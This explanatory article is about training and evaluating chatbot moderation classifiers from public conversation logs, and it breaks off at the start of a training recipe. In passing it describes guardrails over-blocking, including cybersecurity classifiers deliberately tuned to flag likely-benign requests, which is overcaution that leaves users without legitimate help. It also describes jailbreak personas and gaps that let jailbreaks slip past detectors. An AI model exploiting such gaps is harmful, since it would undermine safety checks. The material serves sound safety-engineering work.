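# Training moderation classifiers on logged chatbot conversations: how closely they match proprietary systems, and where they fail

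## What a moderation classifier decides and how its errors are counted

A moderation classifier, also called a guardrail model or guard model, reads a prompt, a chatbot's reply or a whole conversation and decides whether it breaks a content policy. Companies run these models alongside chatbots to catch prohibited material, such as weapon-making instructions and harassment. Since 2023, researchers have also trained small classifiers on conversation logs, which record what real users typed and what the chatbot replied, and compared them with the closed systems that AI companies run. In a well-known early example, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million logged conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* and used some of them to train a seven-billion-parameter classifier. They reported that it performed about as well as GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

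The policy is the set of written rules and harm categories that defines a violation. Zheng and colleagues used a short policy with five categories (hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and harassment), a sentence or two on each, and "none of the above" for everything else. Some of its rules may surprise readers. Abuse of chess players counts as harassment rather than hate because chess players are not a protected group. Any content that depicts death or injury counts as violence, which, read literally, includes most crime novels. Anything meant to arouse sexual excitement counts as sexual content, whereas a policy printed in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran with the chipmaker NVIDIA, expressly allows a steamy romance scene between consenting adults. Flagging that scene could be correct under the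 first policy and an error under the second, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which policy was used.

### Where the classifier sits

An operator can place a classifier before the chatbot, after it, or on both sides. An input check stops a bad prompt before the chatbot generates a reply. An output check catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests, but the operator may have to hold the text back until the check finishes. According to *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its moderation service, scores for a streamed reply arrive only once the whole reply is complete. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that operators should compare these arrangements for their own product instead of adopting one universal rule. They judge each arrangement by the share of turns in which the user receives a harmless and relevant reply and the share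 in which the user receives a harmful one.

A classifier's block is separate from the chatbot's own refusal. Developers train chatbots to decline some requests, which they do in ordinary text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that software using Claude's programming interface receives a special stop reason when a classifier intervenes, but plain text when the model itself declines. The two layers can also fail independently. *FreoStream* (2026) describes external guardrails blocking an exchange even though the chatbot would have given a safe and helpful answer. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can itself trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

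*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) separates three questions: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Its example is a user who asks how to kill a Python process, that is, stop a running program. A chatbot might explain the command, or it might misread the question and refuse to help with violence. Both replies are harmless, so only the refusal label distinguishes the helpful reply from the mistaken refusal.

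*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) formalizes this by writing an item as x = (p, a), where p is a prompt and a is an optional reply. Each item's label is three binary values that record whether the request is harmful, whether the reply complies and whether the reply is harmful. The helpful Python answer has the label (0, 1, 0) and the mistaken refusal (0, 0, 0). If a user asks for a bomb recipe and the chatbot refuses, the label is (1, 0, 0). A prompt classifier should flag that exchange, but a reply classifier should not. Because both can be correct while disagreeing, a benchmark that labels prompts can count correct decisions as errors when the system under test judges replies.

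A flag is a classifier's positive result for an item, and the operator decides what to do next. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists actions such as adding instructions to steer the reply, stopping the reply entirely, and warning the account holder or terminating the account. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, many requests blocked on the company's Fable models go to a less capable model instead.

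### The proprietary systems used for comparison

A proprietary moderation system is a closed system that does this job. It can be a dedicated moderation service, a general model prompted to act as a moderator, or a company's internal classifier.

OpenAI's Moderation API is the dedicated service that appears most often in this literature. A developer sends it text or an image, and it returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false verdict for each of 13 categories, plus one overall flag. The score represents the model's confidence, and the threshold is the score above which the classifier flags an item. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not.

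Perspective API, from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, works in a similar way on online comments but lets the user set the threshold. Its scores are hard to interpret because, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real stream of comments. When OpenAI replaced the model behind its own service, it promised in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that scores would be calibrated to reflect the likelihood that content belongs to a category. A threshold of 0.7 therefore does not carry over from one service to another.

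A prompted general model is a chatbot model, such as GPT-4, that receives the written policy and the message and returns a label. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure for this. Policy experts label a small set of examples, GPT-4 labels the same set without seeing their answers, and the experts study the disagreements and clarify the policy until they are satisfied with it. GPT-4's labels can then be used to fine-tune a much smaller model. Training labels produced by another model instead of by people are called teacher labels, and they are central to classifiers trained on logs.

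OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy. It infers the rules from thousands of labelled examples, so a change of policy requires retraining. With a prompted model, the operator edits the text of the policy instead. But a general model can also refuse to classify a message. When Zheng and colleagues asked Claude 2 to categorise a role-play prompt about suicide, it apologised, declined to role-play and suggested a more uplifting conversation.

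Internal classifiers run on a company's own traffic, and outsiders can observe them only through the product. Anthropic uses several prompted or fine-tuned Claude models at a time, each checking for a particular kind of harm. On the Fable models, these checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files and search results the user didn't type. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner is a model that reasons from a written policy. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. Because these systems are internal, researchers are limited in what they can compare their own classifiers with. Zheng and colleagues and Rao and colleagues both used OpenAI's moderation service and a prompted GPT-4, which any developer could query. When their papers report matching a proprietary system, they mean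 those two, not whatever OpenAI ran internally at the time.

### Why anyone trains their own

Zheng and colleagues started by reviewing sample conversations, where they found harmful messages that OpenAI's moderation service had not flagged. These included a racist remark written as two lines of program code and a story in which a teacher offers to show a class of boys how to hang a person.

Abuse in chatbot conversations doesn't look much like abuse in a comment section. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) observes that people on social media typically post their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. Instead of writing an insult, a chatbot user may ask for a story that contains one, or ask the chatbot to pretend to be "Peebo", a fictional bot with no ethical restrictions. The Peebo request is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a chatbot to produce what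 its rules forbid, and it contains no rude words. This difference is the main argument for training classifiers on chatbot logs instead of existing comment datasets.

The other motive Zheng and colleagues give is privacy, because organisations may be reluctant to send sensitive user data to an outside service. An organisation that holds the classifier's weights can run it on its own machines, so the conversations stay there.

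Rao and colleagues also raise cost and stability, describing the API tools as "costly and non-static". OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, so the cost argument applies mostly to prompted general models. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark of moderation under changing rules, warns that the expense and delay of frontier models may be prohibitive in real-time applications, and a moderation check may have to run on every message.

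Perspective API shows why stability is a concern. Hartmann and colleagues recount that Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing it, publishing a changelog, or letting users stay on a fixed version, so researchers could not compare scores from different dates. The service shuts down after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* rules out direct help with migration. OpenAI gives developers more warning, stating in its guide that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that custom policies built on the scores may need recalibration. Developers who download a classifier can keep the same version until they choose to change it.

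The standard for success depends on why an organisation wants its own classifier. If the reason is privacy or cost, a classifier that matches the proprietary system, or perhaps falls slightly short, is good enough. An organisation worried about content the proprietary system missed needs a classifier that does better on those messages, but that improvement doesn't guarantee that the classifier will perform well on ordinary traffic.

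### Counting the errors

In an invented set of 100 messages, human reviewers have agreed that ten violate the policy: six are sexual, three violent and one harassing. Prevalence, the share of all items that are violations, is therefore 10%. A classifier flags twelve messages. Eight are real violations, although it labels the harassing one as violent. The other four are harmless, but it labels one as sexual, two as violent and one as harassing.

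| Decision | Rightly flagged (true positives) | Wrongly flagged (false positives) | Wrongly passed (false negatives) | Rightly passed (true negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 8 | 4 | 2 | 86 |
| Sexual | 5 | 1 | 1 | 93 |
| Violence | 2 | 3 | 1 | 94 |
| Harassment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| Three categories pooled | 7 | 5 | 3 | 285 |

The top row covers only whether a message breaks the policy, regardless of category. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are violations, is 8 of 12, or 0.67. Recall, the share of violations that the classifier flags, is 8 of 10, or 0.80. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages that it flags, is 4 of 90, or about 4%. Some authors instead report specificity, the share of harmless messages that pass, which here is about 96%.

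Precision and the false-positive rate both depend on the same four mistakes and are easy to confuse. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its classifier flags only 4% of harmless messages, even though one in three of its flags is wrong. Precision would fall further if violations were rarer, even if the false-positive rate stayed the same.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide when most messages are harmless. This classifier scores 94%, but one that never flagged anything would score 90%. Researchers therefore tend to report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

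F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

The same figure can be calculated directly from the counts by dividing twice the true positives by the sum of twice the true positives and both kinds of error, which gives 16 / (16 + 4 + 2). This formula leaves out the 86 harmless messages that passed, so adding more easy messages that the classifier correctly passes would not raise its score.

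Micro-F1 applies when the classifier must also name the category. It adds up the counts across all categories and computes F1 from the totals. The harassing message, a success in the top row, now counts as two errors, a false positive for violence and a miss for harassment. Micro-F1 for the same classifier on the same messages is 14 / (14 + 5 + 3), or 0.64.

Common categories dominate micro-F1, so the classifier's failure to identify any harassment correctly barely lowers it. The failure lowers macro-F1 much more, because macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores. Those scores are 0.83, 0.50 and 0, which average 0.44. Three papers could therefore report 0.73, 0.64 and 0.44 for identical performance.

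All of these numbers depend on the threshold. If the operator raises it until the classifier flags only six messages, all of them real violations, precision rises to 1.00, recall drops to 0.60, and F1 is 0.75, almost what it was before. But the two settings affect users quite differently. At the lower threshold, the classifier flags four harmless messages, which is over-blocking, and misses two violations, which is under-blocking. At the higher threshold, it flags no harmless messages but misses four violations. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but an operator may have good reason to give one more weight than the other.

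Anthropic, for example, has heavily favored recall. It says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were likely benign, as a "safety margin" to leave fewer harmful requests undetected. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company sought to reduce false alarms in biology by rewriting the classifier's rules, creating new training data based on them, and retraining the model. Retraining can in principle reduce both false alarms and missed harmful requests, whereas changing the threshold can only reduce one at the expense of the other.

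## Choosing, sampling and labelling logged conversations

A classifier's training data depend on which log the developer uses, which messages they take from it, and who or what labels those messages. AI companies can use conversations with their own users, but almost everyone else relies on a few public logs. Many of the people in those logs were trying out a chatbot rather than using one for everyday tasks.

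### Where the public logs come from

LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a free website that required no registration. Between April and August 2023, visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side, and Zheng and colleagues regularly published leaderboards to keep people interested. The million conversations involve 25 models and 210,479 IP addresses, the log's closest measure of the number of users. Almost half the conversations are with Vicuna-13B because it was the site's default.

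ToxicChat is a much smaller dataset from the same source. Lin and colleagues sampled messages that people sent to the Vicuna demo between March 30 and April 12, 2023. They kept only the user's first message in each conversation and dropped the few that were not in English. The two datasets' collection periods overlap, so a developer who trains on LMSYS-Chat-1M and tests on ToxicChat should check whether any messages appear in both.

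WildChat offered people free access to OpenAI's models, through apps on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, if they agreed to have their conversations collected. The first release contains a million conversations. A much larger release, WildChat-4.8M, includes conversations up to July 2025.

*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses conversations that people had already made public. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all let users share a conversation through a public link. The researchers found such links through the Internet Archive and saved the pages with an automated browser.

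The flag rates below come from OpenAI's moderation service, except for ToxicChat, where people decided which messages were toxic.

| Log | Source | Users' agreement | Conversations | Languages | User messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Free chat site, 2023 | Terms of use | 1,000,000 | 154 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Free access to OpenAI's models | Explicit opt-in | 1,000,000 in the first release | 76 in the later release | 6.05% in the first release |
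| ToxicChat | Vicuna demo, two weeks in 2023 | Notice on the site | 10,166 first messages | Over 99% English | 7.10% |
| ShareChat | Public links from five platforms, 2023–2025 | Users published the link | 142,808 | 95 | 2.9% |

These rates are only a rough guide to how the logs differ, because they depend on what is counted. Zheng and colleagues count an LMSYS-Chat-1M conversation as flagged if the service flagged any message in it, from either the user or the chatbot, which gives 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) uses the flags that come with the dataset and reports that 3.65% of user messages in the English conversations were flagged. The number of languages also depends on the method. Zheng and colleagues detected 154, whereas Yan and colleagues list 65 for the same data.

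The larger WildChat release has a more serious limitation for this purpose. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), its creators removed 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the total, leaving 3.2 million in the public version. The removed conversations are the ones most needed to train a moderation classifier. Any violations that remain are ones the toxicity filter missed, so a developer who uses the public version as a source of harmless examples will teach the classifier to miss them too.

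The logs also differ in ways that are hard to identify. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to guess which of seven datasets a conversation came from. They hid the chatbot's replies and removed giveaways such as "NAME_1", the placeholder for redacted names, which appears in 28.2% of their LMSYS conversations. The classifier was right 53% of the time, against 14% by chance. Its accuracy was 78.7% when the choice was only between WildChat and LMSYS, and still 74.9% after they selected conversations to match the two sets on topic, task, follow-up behaviour and length. A developer therefore can't substitute one log for another just by balancing topics. Suh and Chang also found that the easier two datasets were to tell apart, the more performance fell when a model trained on one was tested on the other, though they tested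 models that imitate users, not moderation classifiers.

### Hobbyists, heavy users and repeated prompts

Zheng and colleagues describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, and such people tend to test limits. Zeng and colleagues found that the moderation service flagged 4.03% of opening messages and 3.25% of later ones, so much of the flagged material came before the chatbot had replied. The share of opening messages flagged for harassment or hate ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across 24 models, which the researchers attribute mainly to the kind of user each model attracted. If a developer samples only conversations with lightly restricted models, the data will look far more hostile than the log as a whole.

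WildChat has a different skew. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat-4.8M with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users made requests similar to those of Copilot's most active users, and a large part of the later traffic consisted of identical templates for jobs such as translation, as though people were using the chat window to run programs. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 IP addresses that had very many conversations or appeared to be shared networks. These were 0.17% of all addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the public dataset.

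A few heavy users can determine what a log appears to be about. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found that story writing was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat. When they allowed only one conversation per IP address and removed repeated openings, requests for explanations became the most common. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) excluded every WildChat conversation that mentioned any of four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, to remove one prolific user.

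Unless developers remove repeated prompts before splitting the data, the same prompt can land in both the training set and the test set, and the classifier can score well on it by memorising it. Exact copies are the easiest to remove. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* deduplicated the public WildChat-4.8M, reducing it from 3.20 million conversations to 2.87 million. Near-copies were a bigger problem. After non-English conversations and those already in the first release had been excluded, a filter for frequently repeated openings cut the remaining conversations from 1,016,665 to 247,830. Harmful prompts repeat too. In the audit by Zeng and colleagues, 37.4% of flagged messages were exact copies of earlier flagged messages, and a single jailbreak template appeared 191 times.

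But removing every duplicate makes the data less representative of real traffic, which includes repetition. If 191 people paste the same jailbreak, an operator has 191 messages to deal with. Zheng and colleagues left duplicates in their release to reflect what users actually sent. A deduplicated set suits training and most testing, but estimating how many messages a classifier will flag per day requires the duplicates.

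Sexual content is the most common flagged category in the older logs. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 33,968 of the 54,427 flagged conversations (62%) were flagged for sexual content, 21,167 for harassment, 9,499 for violence, 3,591 for hate and 863 for self-harm. A conversation can fall into several categories. Training data with these proportions would contain about 39 conversations flagged for sexual content for each one flagged for self-harm.

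The mix is very different in *sharetrawl*, a continually updated dataset that extends ShareChat. It had 244,484 publicly shared conversations in September 2026. Its maintainer used language models to label whole conversations, and 14,998 crossed the threshold for harm. Of those, 84% were labelled as containing misinformation and 13% as containing sexual content. The difference is partly due to who shares conversations and why, since people rarely publish their erotic role-play. Much of it is due to the labelling policy, because OpenAI's service has no category for misinformation and so could not have flagged it in any log.

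### Consent, personal data and licences

The people whose conversations were logged agreed to different things. Before chatting on the LMSYS site, people had to accept terms of use that allowed the researchers to release the conversations. The Vicuna demo displayed a notice that the service collected dialogue data and reserved the right to distribute them under an open licence. WildChat asked for explicit consent to collection, research use and publication. ShareChat's users created public links to show someone a conversation, and nobody asked them about research. Yan and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board and collected nothing behind a login.

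None of these arrangements covers other people whom users mention. Mireshghallah and colleagues print WildChat messages, with names altered, that include a work email about a price negotiation and a lecturer's recommendation letter for a student. WildChat's creators had already run software to remove personal data, but a second tool flagged some in over 70% of the queries the researchers checked. That figure overstates the leakage because the tool counts names, and many names in WildChat belong to fictional characters. The tool flagged more specific details, such as email and street addresses, less often, but almost all of these detections were correct, and many of the details belonged to real people. The researchers also found a genuine passport number.

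Removing names doesn't remove everything sensitive. Almost 15% of the queries touched on topics, such as sexual preferences or drug use, that a personal-data detector doesn't look for. Moderation researchers are especially likely to select these messages because they search the logs for sexual content and self-harm. Lin and colleagues labelled ToxicChat themselves instead of hiring online workers because the messages might still contain personal data, but they did send the messages to OpenAI's and Jigsaw's services.

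Researchers can also combine records in ways that users may not have expected. WildChat replaces each IP address with a code, so that conversations from one address stay linked without revealing it. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) also links conversations from different addresses when the same person is suspected of having written them, but doesn't try to identify anyone. Other researchers who use its data must retrieve the text from the official WildChat dataset, a requirement meant to limit further copying. The maintainer of *sharetrawl* deletes conversations on request, including from earlier versions, but this doesn't affect classifiers already trained on them.

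Licences limit how developers can use and share logged conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M prohibits redistribution, so Zeng and colleagues published their code and totals but share the labelled messages only with people who hold a licence to the original dataset, which makes the labels harder for others to check. ShareChat is licensed for non-commercial research, so a company cannot use it to train a classifier for its product. Yan and colleagues also require anyone using the data to follow the terms of the platform each conversation came from. The *sharetrawl* licence covers only the compilation and its labels, and the platforms' terms still apply to the conversations. A dataset licence cannot give permission to train on a chatbot's replies if the provider's own terms forbid it. Those terms may also restrict training on teacher labels, because they too are outputs of a provider's model.

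### Which messages to label

A random sample keeps violations at their natural frequency, which is useful for measurement but inefficient for training. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early version of its moderation service. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, 3.4% of messages broke at least one rule, and 0.09% broke the rule on self-harm. At that rate, a team that labels 2,000 messages can expect to find about two that break the self-harm rule.

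Developers can save effort by using an existing detector to select messages. Zheng and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring messages in each of OpenAI's five moderation categories and added 1,000 randomly chosen normal ones. This corrects the imbalance between sexual content and self-harm, but it makes the selection stricter in some categories than in others. The service flagged sexual content in almost 34,000 conversations, so the sexual examples are the most extreme of a very large group. It flagged self-harm in only 863 conversations, so the top 1,000 self-harm messages probably include most of those it flagged, even borderline ones.

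The violations the detector missed are a bigger problem. In a hypothetical log of 10,000 messages, 500 are violations. The detector flags 400 messages, of which 300 are violations. The developer can take top-scoring messages only from those 400, so the 200 missed violations remain among the 9,600 unflagged messages. If the developer draws 1,000 "normal" messages from the 9,600, about 21 will be violations. Labelling all 1,000 harmless because the detector passed them would add those 21 errors to the training data.

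Missed violations also tend to share features. Many jailbreaks, for example, contain no rude words. Zeng and colleagues compared OpenAI's flags with word patterns they had written to catch insults, threats and jailbreaks aimed at the chatbot. The service had flagged only 38.6% of the messages that matched a pattern. Many of the patterns were unreliable, so the service did not necessarily miss violations in the other 61.4%. The jailbreak patterns were much more reliable. When the researchers used a language model to check a sample of the matches, it classified 82.4% as genuine. Including matches from such patterns when sampling conversations is an easy way to find messages that a content detector overlooks.

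Selecting only high-scoring messages also leaves out harmless messages that resemble violations. Markov and colleagues found that having too few of these led their model to rate the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful by itself. A public dataset they used contained 21 examples with the phrase, 17 of them hateful. The four harmless examples included a warning that threatening to kill immigrants leads to jail.

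OpenAI's solution in 2022 was active learning, in which the current model helps decide what people should label next. The team first drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal data and scored every message. It then selected messages for labelling in several ways at once:

- at random, so that part of the training data still resembled real traffic;
- at random from those that scored above a threshold in some category, which were likely violations;
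- from those that scored closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

The team pooled these selections and weighted each metadata group by the square root of its size so that no single group could dominate. A group with 100 times as many messages as another therefore received only ten times the weight.

To test the method, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round they trained a model, used it to score 500,000 production messages, selected about 2,000 for labelling and added them to the training set. They did the same with random selection for comparison. About 40% of the actively selected messages were violations, against 3.4% of the random ones. Self-harm made up 1.85% of the actively selected messages and 0.09% of the random ones, or about 37 and two examples in 2,000. The model trained on the actively selected messages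 also improved more in every category on a separate set of production traffic.

A violation that the model scores at 0.02 is neither above the threshold nor close enough to 0.5 for uncertainty sampling to select it, so only the random part of the sample can find it. OpenAI has since replaced that model, and the company's traffic in 2022 came largely from developers sending long prompts with worked examples, not from people chatting. The exact gains may not carry over to a chat log, but some random selection is still needed there to find violations that the model scores low.

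### Labels from people

ToxicChat shows how much work it takes to label even a small dataset by hand. Four of the researchers first marked the same 720 messages as toxic or not, and counted a message as toxic when at least three agreed that it was. They found that 7.22% of the messages were toxic and reported 96.11% agreement. During this trial they noticed that some users were trying to trick the chatbot with harmless-looking text, and added a separate label for these jailbreaks.

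Like plain accuracy, raw agreement looks high when few messages are toxic. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If ToxicChat's 96.11% is the average agreement between two annotators, kappa is about 0.71, because chance alone would produce about 86.6% agreement.

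Lin and colleagues also found a way to reduce the labelling work from the trial. Perspective API was not accurate enough to label the messages for them, but messages with very low scores were almost always harmless. They therefore labelled everything that scored below about 0.037 as non-toxic without reading it. In the trial, this rule would have missed one of 48 toxic messages. In the first stage of the full project, it meant they did not have to read 4,668 of 7,599 messages, or about 60%.

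With a sample of only 48, one miss is statistically compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 11%. The misses are also unlikely to be typical, because Perspective was trained on online comments and tends to give low scores to politely phrased requests. The researchers limited the effect of these misses by scoring classifiers only on messages that people had read. They also labelled another 2,756 messages by hand to enlarge the test set. Two annotators reviewed each message, and the group discussed disagreements. The researchers then used GPT-4 to check the messages marked non-toxic for any toxic ones the annotators had overlooked. This check could only add toxic labels, because it did not cover messages wrongly marked toxic.

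Annotators agree less on harder questions. For WildGuardTest, the human-labelled test set that accompanies the WildGuard classifier, Rao and colleagues had three annotators judge 1,725 pairs of prompts and replies. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two people, was 0.72 for whether the reply was a refusal, 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether the reply was harmful. The researchers used the majority label and dropped items on which no two annotators agreed. The test set treats a two-to-one majority as the correct answer, so some of a classifier's apparent errors match the label that one of the three annotators chose.

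Clear instructions help annotators, and Markov and colleagues refined theirs in regular sessions where annotators and auditors discussed difficult cases and rewrote the rules. They also stopped auditing random samples, since nearly all the messages in them were harmless and easy to label. For each category, an auditor checked ten messages that annotators had labelled as violations and ten that the model scored above 50%, and the team used the results to calculate the annotators' F1 score. To find older mistakes, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. Auditors checked a sample of the labels that the models disagreed with, and if more than 30% were wrong, annotators relabelled every disputed message.

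### Labels from a moderation service

Labels from a moderation service are cheap, and LMSYS-Chat-1M includes them for every message. Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's service to label the 1,888 logged prompts in WildGuard's training data, half harmful and half benign. The prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat and make up about 2% of the training set, most of which is synthetic.

Two moderation tools can disagree about a large share of violations. WildChat applied both OpenAI's moderation service and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier trained on online comments, to the user messages in its first release. The percentages below are shares of all user messages.

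| | OpenAI flags | OpenAI passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify flags | 3.73 | 4.39 | 8.12 |
| Detoxify passes | 2.32 | 89.56 | 91.88 |
| Total | 6.05 | 93.95 | 100 |

The tools agree on 3.73 + 89.56 = 93.29% of messages. If each flagged messages at its own rate but independently of the other, they would agree on 0.0812 × 0.0605 + 0.9188 × 0.9395, or 86.81%. Kappa is therefore

κ = (0.9329 − 0.8681) / (1 − 0.8681) ≈ 0.49

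which is close to the agreement between people on the hardest WildGuardTest question. But of all the messages that at least one tool flagged, 10.44% of the total, both flagged only about a third.

The overlap can also give an estimate of how many violations both tools missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, then make a second catch and see what share of it carries a mark. If the second catch contains half of the marked fish, it probably contains about half of all the fish. Here, OpenAI's service flagged 3.73 of the 8.12 that Detoxify flagged, or 46%. If it also found 46% of all violations, the true prevalence would be

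8.12% × 6.05% / 3.73% ≈ 13.2%

and 2.7% of all messages would be violations that neither tool caught.

This calculation assumes that every flag is correct and that both tools are meant to detect the same kinds of violation. It also assumes independence, meaning that a real violation caught by one tool is no more likely than other real violations to be caught by the other. Independence is doubtful because both tools detect blatant abuse more easily than subtle abuse, so they catch many of the same messages and miss many of the same ones. They also share some training data. Detoxify was trained on online comments published by Jigsaw, and Markov and colleagues used half of that collection's training examples for OpenAI's 2022 model. If the tools overlap more than they would under independence, the estimate is too low. In the extreme case, a type of jailbreak that neither tool can detect adds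 nothing to any of the three numbers, however common it is.

False flags, by contrast, make the estimate too high. WildChat counted a message as toxic when Detoxify scored it above 0.1, a low threshold that probably let in many harmless messages. If half of the messages that only one tool flagged were harmless, the calculation would become 5.93% × 4.89% / 3.73%, or about 7.8%. The estimate is also too high if the tools specialise in different kinds of violation, because they then flag fewer of the same messages. The 13% figure suggests that one service's flags may fall well short of the total, but it is not a measurement of prevalence.

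The difference matters for anyone who uses unflagged messages as harmless examples. At a true prevalence of 13.2%, about 7.6% of the messages that OpenAI's service passed would be violations; at the lower estimate of 7.8%, about 3% would be. Reading a few hundred randomly chosen unflagged messages would give a better estimate than either calculation. Zeng and colleagues read 29 messages that neither of their detectors had flagged and found four cases of the mistreatment they were looking for. The sample is tiny, but if it were representative, even the bottom of their confidence interval, 5.5%, would mean that the detectors missed more messages than they flagged.

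Adding more detectors doesn't produce a consensus. In *sharetrawl*, Detoxify flags 1.69% of individual messages at a threshold of 0.5, while Llama Guard 3 1B, a small moderation classifier from Meta, flags 4.80% of the same messages at a threshold of 0.9. Different thresholds and policies both contribute to this gap, and flag rates alone don't show which detector is closer to what a given operator wants.

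### Labels from a general model

Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label most of WildGuard's synthetic replies and then had people check 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of annotators on 92% of items for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal. The people who labelled the test set also agreed with one another least on response harm, so part of GPT-4's 18% disagreement there is probably a matter of judgement.

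The audit covered synthetic material. The researchers decided that the logged prompts, which OpenAI's service had labelled, did not need such a check. The audit is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 would label real conversations equally well. Synthetic prompts are likely to be easier to label, because a model wrote each one to fit a particular category of harm or to be clearly benign.

Labelling with a model can go wrong for mundane reasons. Zeng and colleagues used a Claude model to judge whether flagged messages really contained the abuse or jailbreak they were flagged for. They stored only the first 600 characters of each message, and in 13.2% of cases the relevant words came later, so the model never received them. Excluding those cases raised the share judged genuine from 37.6% to 40.0%. The researchers also failed to keep the labelling prompt, so nobody can reproduce the labels exactly.

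Labelling a large log is also expensive. The maintainer of *sharetrawl* had a cheap model read every conversation and pass anything even mildly suspicious to Claude Opus 4.8, which gave the final score. This resembles ToxicChat's use of Perspective, but the check on it was far larger. Claude Opus 4.8 read 2,000 conversations that the cheap model had rejected and flagged one. Extrapolated to all 151,783 rejected conversations, that is about 76 missed, compared with 14,998 found. Even if 429 were missed, the upper limit of the confidence interval, the two-step process would have found 97% of what Claude Opus 4.8 would have flagged by reading everything. That figure does not account for Claude Opus 4.8's own errors.

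### What a student inherits from its teacher

A classifier trained on a teacher's labels, often called the student, learns the teacher's policy as well as how the teacher applies it. If the teacher labels every death as violence, the student will flag murder mysteries, and more data labelled the same way will only make it do so more consistently. If the teacher has no category for misinformation, the student will treat misinformation as harmless.

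A student model is more likely to copy its teacher's labelling errors when they follow a pattern. Suppose a log contains 100 nearly identical requests for a bomb recipe, and the teacher marks ten of them as harmless at random. A student that learns what the requests have in common will follow the other 90 labels and flag all 100, making fewer errors than its teacher. But if the teacher marks every bomb request presented as fiction as harmless, the student will learn that fiction makes the request acceptable.

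A student can avoid some of these errors if its labels come from a better-informed source than the teacher's unaided reading. Zheng and colleagues used OpenAI's service to choose messages but GPT-4 to explain how the policy applied to them. The service's blind spots still limited which messages the student saw, but the student learned from GPT-4's explanations of those messages, including the supposedly normal ones. The resulting classifier did better than a newer version of the service on messages that the previous version had missed, so learning from obvious violations helped it recognise less obvious ones.

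WildGuard is the clearest case of a student model outperforming its teacher, GPT-4. Rao and colleagues report that it was up to 3.9% better at recognising harmful prompts written as jailbreaks. This may be because of how they built the data. They started with a plain request, harmful or benign, and had a model disguise it using tactics taken from real conversations. They therefore knew the intent in advance, whereas someone labelling a real jailbreak has to infer it from the disguised prompt. The training set also included 9,491 prompts from datasets written by people, which added judgements that did not depend on GPT-4. WildGuard did worse than GPT-4 at recognising refusals, where the researchers relied on GPT-4's labels and on difficult examples GPT-4 had written. Its F1 was 92.8, against 98.1 for GPT-4, on a set of replies to harmless questions that sound dangerous and to harmful questions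 that resemble them.

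## Training the classifier and measuring what the logs add

A team usually fine-tunes an existing model on its labelled messages, which means continuing that model's training with examples of the new task. The classifier's score therefore depends on the underlying model, the labels and the choice of messages. Researchers can isolate what the logs contribute only by training the same model with and without them, and few have done so.

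### The Vicuna-moderator recipe

Zheng and colleagues named their classifier Vicuna-moderator-7B, after the chatbot they built it from. The recipe has four steps:

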